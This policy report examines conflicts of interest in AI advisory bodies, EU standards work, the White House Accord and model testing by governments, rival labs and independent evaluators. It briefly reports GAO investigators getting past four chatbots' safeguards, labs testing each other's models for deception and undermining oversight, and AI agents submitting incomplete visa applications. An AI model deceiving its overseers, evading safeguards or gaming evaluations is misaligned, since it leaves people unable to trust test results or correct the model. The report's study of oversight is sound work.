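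The finding depends on how the government measures an interest. When the FDA granted a waiver to the member with stock in two companies, it considered the stock as a share of the member's investments. A small share of a very rich adviser's investments can be a lot of money. An investor with $500 million who kept 1% of it in one AI company would have $5 million at stake. That is fifty times the $100,000 limit the FDA used in the early 2000s, when it automatically excluded advisers who had more than that invested in an affected company.

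Technology executives and investors also sit on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump re-established in January 2025. How section 208 applies to them depends on their legal status and the topic. A member who serves as a special government employee can discuss broad science policy without a waiver. Advising on a testing requirement for frontier models would carry more legal risk, because the requirement would apply to only a few companies. The exemption for jobs would do little for a founder, whose wealth is mostly in shares. The founder would need a waiver, but could get one under the easier test if the government's need for advice outweighed the conflict.

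A 1989 executive order lets the White House counsel grant these waivers for committees that the president creates. The counsel works for the president who chose the members, so has little incentive to reject any of them. The public can request a copy of any waiver and read the reasons for it, but members who serve as representatives do not need a waiver.

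## Which existing AI bodies include competing developers?

Competing developers already serve with officials on several bodies that deal only with AI. None of these bodies can stop a company from releasing a model, but regulators, customers or courts may later rely on the advice and standards they write. Some of the best-known arrangements are not joint bodies, because either no public authority takes part or companies have no seats.

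| Body | Members | Powers | Output and status, December 2026 | Joint body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board | Company heads, officials, academics, civil rights leaders | Advice | One framework; disbanded in 2025 | Yes, while it existed |
| US AI Consortium | Companies, universities and non-profits, led by a federal agency | Advice and joint research | Contributions to federal guidance; active | Yes |
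| INCITS frontier AI project | Open to industry, government, academia and civil society | Writes a voluntary standard | Opened in June 2026 | Yes, if officials join |
| Drafting of the EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs, model providers, officials, other groups | Wrote a voluntary code | Finished in July 2025 | Yes, temporarily |
| Group of Code signatories | Companies that signed, with the EU's AI Office | Discusses how to apply the Code | Active | Yes |
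| JTC 21 (EU) | Experts from companies, consultancies, universities and civil society; officials observe | Writes standards that can gain legal effect | First standard in July 2026; others late | Yes |
| China's national technical committees | Officials, state institutes, universities, companies | Write national standards | Several AI standards; active | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers | Shares information, publishes guidance | Technical reports; active | No |
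| Appia Foundation | OpenAI and other founders | Writes criteria for assessing AI | Newly founded | No |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by agreement with the president | None over other companies | First deadline on 31 December | No |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Officials | Recommends policy | Report due in early 2027 | No |

### Advice and standards in the United States

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company joined. So did the head of Delta Air Lines, which had more reason to ask for safe products because it would buy AI rather than sell it. That November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for safety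 among cloud companies, developers and infrastructure operators.

The board could not make anyone follow the framework. In January 2025, under a new president, the department ended all its advisory committee memberships, including the board's. The board's weakness was that a new administration could dismiss it before anyone knew whether its advice worked. The unpaid executives of the 1950s had the opposite problem, staying on because no event marked when they should leave.

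The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, leads a much larger group called the AI Consortium. NIST launched it in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists it among the many standards efforts the company takes part in. Members contribute expertise to NIST's work on measuring and managing AI risks, but NIST decides what guidance to publish. The consortium is separate from CAISI's agreements to test individual developers' models.

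The NIST consortium's size makes it hard for a few developers to dominate a meeting. Size does less to reduce NIST's dependence on those developers, because only a handful of members have trained a frontier model.

A more formal project opened in June 2026. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an ANSI-accredited standards body, is preparing a framework for managing the risks specific to frontier AI, including new cyber and biological threats. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academia and civil society to take part, and quotes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum in support of the project.

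Under ANSI's usual balance criterion, developers could hold up to a third of the votes on a safety standard, or nearly half on any other standard. A framework for protecting the public from biological threats sounds like a safety standard, but INCITS might not classify it as one because it would describe how companies manage risk rather than how a product must perform.

### A code that the companies did not write themselves

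The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act describes these duties in broad terms, so the European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a Code of Practice to explain how to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code but must obey the Act either way.

Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the process and drafted the text. The process took nine months and involved more than a thousand stakeholders, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The Act gave model providers a leading role and other groups a supporting one. Providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, without other stakeholders present, according to *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns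 against corporate lobbying.

Independent chairs did the drafting, so companies could not vote on their own duties. But holding separate workshops lost the advantage that Krishna and Morgan found in letting opposed advisers answer each other. A consumer group could comment on a published draft, but it could not challenge a provider's claim in a workshop it did not attend.

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the "systemic risks" that providers of the most capable models would have to assess. The final Code requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Providers may still have to consider discrimination, but only if they identify it as a systemic risk themselves.

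This change reduced what providers had to do, as one would expect from industry pressure. Another possible reason is that the chairs doubted that the Act allowed the requirement. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models' capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The drafts don't show which reason mattered more.

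The final Code also leaves companies a lot of discretion. Companies that follow it choose safety measures that they consider "appropriate" or in line with the state of the art, and justify their choices. This suits a field where methods change quickly, but it also lets two companies with similar models take different precautions and both claim to comply.

Gardhouse and colleagues mention concerns that leading American providers had privileged access near the end of the drafting. Their source is an article one of them co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm the claim. They count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

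The signatories now meet in a group led by the AI Office to discuss how to apply the Code. This group is also a joint body, but without the independent chairs who drafted the text. Its discussions could matter a great deal, because what counts as "appropriate" depends on what the AI Office and the companies come to accept as normal.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

For high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and border control, the EU relies on technical standards instead of a code. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021, and the Commission later asked it to write the standards for the AI Act. The Commission left out a third organisation, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

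Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft a standard by consensus. The public can comment on the draft, and then the national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied with the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat it as complying with the part of the law that the standard covers.

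CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to belong to the committee:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The companies included Microsoft and IBM, with four current employees each, as well as Amazon, Google and Huawei. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in fields as different as telecoms and medical devices, so the 54 were not a bloc of AI developers.

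The list is incomplete. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that the committee has more than 300 experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory may have found fewer than half of them. Members who mention their membership on LinkedIn may also differ from those who do not.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of how many of the experts come from industry. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire, whose results are on a platform closed to the public.

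Both counts could be right, because who has the majority depends largely on how to classify consultants whose interests are unknown. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's list described themselves as independent, only 38% of the people listed would count as industry. A consultant may advise a university one month and Microsoft the next, and JTC 21 does not require consultants to declare their clients publicly.

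### Votes and voices

Headcounts also don't show how companies can gain influence through several countries at once. A multinational with offices across Europe can join the national standards body in each of those countries. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of hearing very similar opinions from people representing seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. A former representative of a consumer organisation described a similar case involving two countries.

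Companies can most directly influence votes through the national committees. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. In the UK, whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit, two of 89 came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position but can influence the discussion that produces it.

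The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. They cannot vote, but they have some influence over the drafting. The small business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness. According to the European Commission, the unions' organisation receives an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work across all industries.

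Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write the standards or vote. The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems. This is a fair objection to excluding companies from drafting, but a weaker argument against requiring participants to disclose whom they work for. On 27 November, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness.

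### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest evidence of industry pressure on a text concerns quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems meet the rules. The AI Act requires these procedures for high-risk systems. Many large companies already knew ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI, well. An expert active on both the international committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push" from American technology companies to use it for the Act.

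A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and was also editing JTC 21's text on the subject. The editor may have had honest reasons to reuse the earlier work, since a company that sells worldwide saves money by following one standard, and customers may benefit from the lower cost. But the two texts had different purposes, because ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

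Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software unfairly rejects older people. A manager who considers only the risk to the company could weigh the chance of a lawsuit against the profit from releasing the software early. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants matters even if none of them is likely to sue.

The push to adopt the international standard failed. JTC 21 instead agreed to go through the text line by line and change whatever did not fit the Act. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the law. The resulting European standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC reports that its experts contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements.

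Companies influenced the starting point but did not get the text they wanted, probably in part because the Commission can refuse a standard. They wanted the presumption of conformity, and ISO/IEC 42001 could not provide that once the Commission had rejected the standard, however many committee votes the companies won.

The companies may have more success with other standards. At the time of Corporate Europe Observatory's study, more than a third of the standards under development at JTC 21 were highly similar to international ones. Corporate representatives edited six of the seven international standards for which the group found an editor. Much of a standard's text may therefore reflect companies' preferences before anyone at JTC 21 proposes a change. Some of that text will be harmless, such as shared definitions of technical terms, so the overlap alone does not show that the standards are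 too weak.

### Late standards and a weak fallback

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. The first, EN 18286, did not gain legal effect until 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. It covers the Act's quality management requirements, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, and leaves requirements such as accuracy and human oversight to other standards.

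Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of delaying on purpose because they preferred international standards. A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives more ordinary reasons: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, many experts had never drafted one, and consensus took time. These explanations are compatible, and commercial interest can also slow a committee without any company planning a delay, as with the internet standards that Simcoe studied.

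The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI safety components in products to August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that lawmakers wanted the necessary standards to be ready first. This was reasonable, because small companies would have struggled to interpret the law without them. But a company that disliked the duties also gained 16 months because its standards committee failed to finish on time.

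Under the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards process fails. Like the supervisor that Thomas proposed, the Commission can use this power to press companies to compromise.

In February 2026, however, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications, although it was concerned about the delays. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The fallback of common specifications then gave companies little reason to hurry, because they could expect a later deadline instead of a rule written by officials.

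The Commission may have lacked an attractive alternative. About a dozen of its officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, but writing standards takes more work than finding faults in them. The Commission also decided to assess the finished standards itself. For earlier standards it had used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has people on JTC 21 and clients in the industry. Doing the assessment itself gave the Commission an independent check on quality, but not a quick way to produce a replacement.

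### Chinese companies under closer supervision

China also has rival AI companies on its standards committees, but the state controls the process much more closely. The TC260 committee writes national cybersecurity standards, including some for AI. Officials and state research institutes work on it with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. In December 2024, the industry ministry announced another technical committee for AI, also with members from competing companies.

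In early 2024, TC260 published security requirements that companies use to assess generative AI services before registering them with the government. Companies help write the tests, but the regulator decides whether a service can launch, so a company that secured a lenient test would still need the regulator's approval.

This arrangement limits companies' power, but it does not guarantee that the tests serve the public. The 2024 requirements cover discrimination and commercial violations, but also content that the government considers a threat to state power. A government with enough power to resist its companies can also use these standards to suppress criticism of itself.

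China discloses more than the EU about who drafts its standards. The front of a Chinese national standard normally lists the organisations that drafted it, so readers can see which rivals took part. The list does not show what each of them wanted or which proposals the committee rejected.

### Industry bodies that write first drafts

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on safety and helps its members share information about threats. Governments have no part in running it, and its role is narrower than the one reported for SAFA.

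OpenAI helped found the newer Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Appia plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can use to check a model or product. It hopes governments will rely on its work, but OpenAI describes no role for them in controlling Appia.

Such criteria can matter as much as the standard. If a standard requires a company to test a model "adequately" for help with cyberattacks, an assessor has to know how many attempts are enough. A demanding standard becomes easy to meet if the assessor's checklist requires only ten attempts when a real attacker would make thousands. Companies that lost an argument over the standard could try again when someone writes the checklist.

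Industry bodies can also influence a joint body by preparing a text before it starts work. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory, in a discussion of European standards, that "those who already have a policy can set the frame." The Frontier Model Forum's reports could serve as the starting text for the INCITS project. This may save time and provide a better first draft than outsiders could write, but outsiders would then have to find what is missing from a document written by the people who know the subject best.

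### Six companies check themselves

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. CNA (2026) names the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised four layers of protection:

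- internal controls to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to stop them from gaining unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
- an independent external auditor to assess the controls
- an independent committee of its own board to oversee the work and receive the reports

The accord is voluntary and creates no body in which one company judges another. This avoids the main danger of dual-role membership, since no Google employee votes on an OpenAI model. But each company chooses its own auditor, and its own directors review the results. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and the accord sets up no agency that can overrule the auditor.

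At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would introduce the controls. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each would "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Auditors hired a month before the standards are due could help make them easier to check, but might later hesitate to criticise standards they had helped to write.

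The accord could still lead to a joint body if government officials joined the regular meetings that the six companies promised to hold to establish standards. Without officials, the meetings would be closer to the private bodies that courts considered in *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*. Crowell & Moring warns that meeting to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow down AI development.

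Neither AI companies nor other outside groups have a seat on the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leader, Clayton, and three other officials: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and the federal personnel director Scott Kupor. They will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Companies can still influence the force by supplying information that its members cannot easily check.

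One of the force's priorities is how companies should report incidents. MeriTalk (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. Mandatory reporting would give the government facts that stay with each company and its auditor under the accord, and would make it easier to notice if the auditors were missing problems.

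The force has 120 days to make its recommendations, until about 1 February 2027. That is one day after the deadline for the companies' board committees to hold their first meetings. The officials will therefore have to advise on whether self-policing is enough before the external auditors have had much time to find anything.

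## Who can fairly test competitors' AI models?

Auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but somebody also has to test the models. Testing creates sharper conflicts of interest than writing standards does. Companies can read a draft standard and object to wording that favours a rival, but they can't see much of what decides a test result. The tester may handle an unreleased model, learn how its safeguards work and find out when it will launch, and a tester from a competing developer could use all of this. The tester could also leak test questions to a developer.

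A tester can favour one model without changing the questions, by giving the models different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model carries out a certain cyberattack in 5% of its attempts. If the tester allows ten attempts, the model has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance is more than 99%.

Tools and computing budgets also affect test results. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how fast models were improving at cyber tasks, it limited them to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI acknowledged this limit was fairly low and that recent models gain the most from a bigger budget. A low limit can therefore make the newest models look less dangerous than they are.

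| Tester | How the tester gets access | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Voluntary agreement with the developer | Fear of losing access; political pressure |
| Rival developer | Contract between the two companies | Wanting the rival to fail, or expecting leniency in return |
| Independent organisation | The developer pays it or lets it in | Wanting another invitation |
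| The developer's own staff, acting for a regulator | Already inside the company | The employer's deadlines and control over their careers |

### Governments test by invitation

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI tests models before release, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. This lets CAISI measure what a model could do for someone who had got around its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can be classified. By May, CAISI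 had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

CAISI has no model of its own to sell, so it can hold five competitors' secrets more safely than any of them could. But it can only encourage developers to fix the problems it finds. Its budget is also small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for an engineer, the entire budget would pay for ten engineers.

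By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others expect the closer connection to bring the center more prominence and money. Outsiders cannot judge who is right while the center's results stay secret.

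The government has been just as reluctant to explain its testing rules. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a non-profit sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones.

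AISI, which the British government set up in November 2023, publishes results for named models. In May 2026, it reported that a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed one simulated cyberattack in six of ten attempts and another, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. Readers can compare such figures with the developer's own claims. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

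In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test it. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI said Anthropic had given access to no organisation outside the United States. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a US official's explanation that "they're American companies".

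On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by Washington. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan's warning that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

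No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a result to keep its access, but it has an incentive to do so. Fladgate reports that a parliamentary committee wants to establish AISI in law. A statute could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain. It would be less effective for a model that the company, or its government, chose to keep in the United States.

A government can also test models without asking their developers. In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the US Congress's auditor, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help with an attack, in less than 12 hours of testing on each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The developers could not prepare for the test or refuse it. But GAO could test only products already on sale, and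 it agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare them. It also used a scenario about explosives for two of the products and a scenario about the electrical grid for the other two.

### Rivals test one another

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models, which they ran to find blind spots in their own testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted manipulation, followed the right instructions, acted deceptively or made up facts. Each company gave the other access to versions of its models with fewer safeguards, according to the news pages of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI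 left out GPT-5, which it had not yet released.

In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more mistakes. Which model ranks higher depends on how the test scores refusals and wrong answers. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 25 right, while another answers 95 and gets 50 right, the second has twice as many correct answers but 45 wrong ones instead of five. A company that chose the scoring rule after seeing these results could make either model look better.

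Anthropic reported that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most of its alignment tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. The praise for o3 suggests that Anthropic was not simply trying to embarrass a competitor. But each company knew the other was about to publish too, which gave both a reason to be polite. Each also knew its own models better, so it may have missed the best ways to draw out dangerous behaviour from the other's. Both warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

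The same month, the public learned that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tools. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026) recounts claims by unnamed sources that OpenAI had also tested Claude on coding and safety questions and used the results to adjust its own models. OpenAI called such testing standard in the industry. Anthropic promised to keep some access open for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise, but it shows why such exercises are hard to police, since an engineer can use the same questions to look for dangers in a competitor's model and to learn how to outperform that model.

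In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed that leading developers get a week or two to review one another's models before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would act only if a company flagged a problem that the developer was not addressing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Competitors' engineers would probably know better than most officials where to look for problems, but they could also change their own prices or launch dates in response to what they saw. Members of the Frontier Model Forum do not share unreleased models, which suggests they are reluctant to take that risk. Also, if two developers agreed to overlook each other's problems, nobody would alert the government.

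OpenAI and Anthropic's proposed agreement to test each other's commercial models is more cautious. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reports that it would be legally binding. Testing models after release would protect the companies' launch plans, but it could not find a danger before customers had the model. Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) noted that the two companies had not completed a deal as of late September.

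### Testers who need another invitation

An independent tester has no competing product, but still needs the developer's cooperation. METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, has declined payment from developers for its evaluations but has relied on them for free access. METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025. If it had insisted on more, OpenAI could have released the model without METR's evaluation. The external auditors under the White House Accord are in an even weaker position, because the companies also pay them.

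In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators who see a model only through a test account cannot tell whether a developer is hiding its worst results. Evaluators embedded in the company could read its internal records and watch how managers respond to a bad result. But people who share an office with a company's engineers for a year may come to see the engineers' deadlines as their own. Regular rotation would help, but it would replace evaluators just as they had learned how the company works. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement if it became uncomfortable.

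A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena shows how dependence on developers can distort a measurement. Users of the site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

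Picking the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average. Private testing also produces data about what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models combined had received about 30%.

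The Arena's operators disputed some of the figures and replied that any developer could submit private versions, that they had published this policy, and that new votes after a release would correct a lucky score. This is a good answer to the problem of random error, but it doesn't address a developer that uses 27 attempts to learn which style of answer wins votes, because that advantage lasts. Several of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they also published evidence that others could check, which is how rivalry between interested parties is supposed to help.

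The other dispute was over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had kept it from revealing OpenAI's involvement earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

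Epoch admitted it should have insisted on more openness. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that it was keeping a separate set OpenAI could not see. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3, may have used much more computing power, and had used a different selection of problems. But customers had only OpenAI's figure for four months, and OpenAI had paid for the test and seen the answers.

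### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

A regulator can also ask a company's own staff to do the checking. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to act on its behalf in certifying aircraft, while they remain on Boeing's payroll. They did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a new flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given a false reading. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the system, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that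 they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

Defenders of delegation point out that the FAA has used it for decades, during which flying became much safer, and that the agency could not hire enough engineers to do all the work itself. Congress accepted much of this argument and kept the system in December 2020, but it gave the FAA more control over which employees could serve and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

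An AI regulator with CAISI's budget would be tempted to delegate for the same reason. It could let a developer's staff run routine tests and keep the unfamiliar ones for itself, but someone would have to decide which tests are routine. Boeing played down the new system, and FAA specialists did not fully understand how powerful it had become. A developer could similarly describe a risky new ability as a small update, so the regulator would need enough of its own experts to reclassify it.

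### Why nuclear operators criticise one another

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other operators. The team watches people work, interviews them and reports what it finds to the plant's managers. INPO then gives the plant a rating, which it shares with the industry's chief executives but not with the public.

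The visitors have a financial reason to be frank. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of every reactor in the country share the extra cost, which can exceed $100 million per reactor. A company with five reactors could therefore owe more than $500 million for an accident at another company's plant, so a visitor who reports a badly maintained pump is also protecting his own employer. Joseph Rees (1994) called his book on the industry *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could also turn the public against every other plant.

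The utilities also had less to hide, because when they founded INPO, most sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for the same customers. They lost nothing by showing a visitor a better maintenance method. A government regulator could also close a plant that ignored INPO. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987, after learning that operators had slept on duty, and INPO then pressed the owner's board until it replaced senior managers.

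AI developers do not pay for one another's accidents. A law could require them to share the cost of a catastrophe above some amount, which would give an engineer from one developer a reason to report a danger in another's model. The law would not remove the temptation to copy that model, and it might make all the developers reluctant to admit publicly that a model had caused the damage, since they would share the cost. INPO's reviews encourage honesty in private and before an accident, so an AI version of INPO would still need an outsider with access to the findings.

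### Safeguards and their costs

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them. In July 2026 NIST opened a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see and scores them all the same way, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Secret questions are expensive to write, and if a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer could record every question it receives. The tester then has to rely on the developer's promise not to do so, run the model on its own machines or keep writing new questions.

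CAISI also needs to know who wrote the test questions. In October, CAISI and the data company Scale AI introduced 600 chemistry questions that models had not seen before (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Meta had bought 49% of Scale in 2025. There is no sign that Meta has seen the questions, but its competitors could reasonably ask who has seen them.

Common settings stop a tester from giving one model more attempts or better tools. They can also hide a dangerous ability, because a model may need different tools from its rivals to show it. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that public testers from ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, agree that the settings should depend on whether the evaluator wants to measure a model's best performance or its normal performance. For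 dangerous abilities, the tester could report one result under common settings and another after trying everything that might help that model, though this roughly doubles the work. Testers should also write down what they intend to measure before they start, as a draft NIST guide recommends (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

A testing body can protect secrets by separating the staff who handle unreleased models from those who write rules with competing developers. This would be difficult for a body with a few dozen employees, because the same few experts may be the best people for both jobs. The body can also make testers wait before they take a job with a competitor, but this would make recruitment harder unless the body paid them while they waited.

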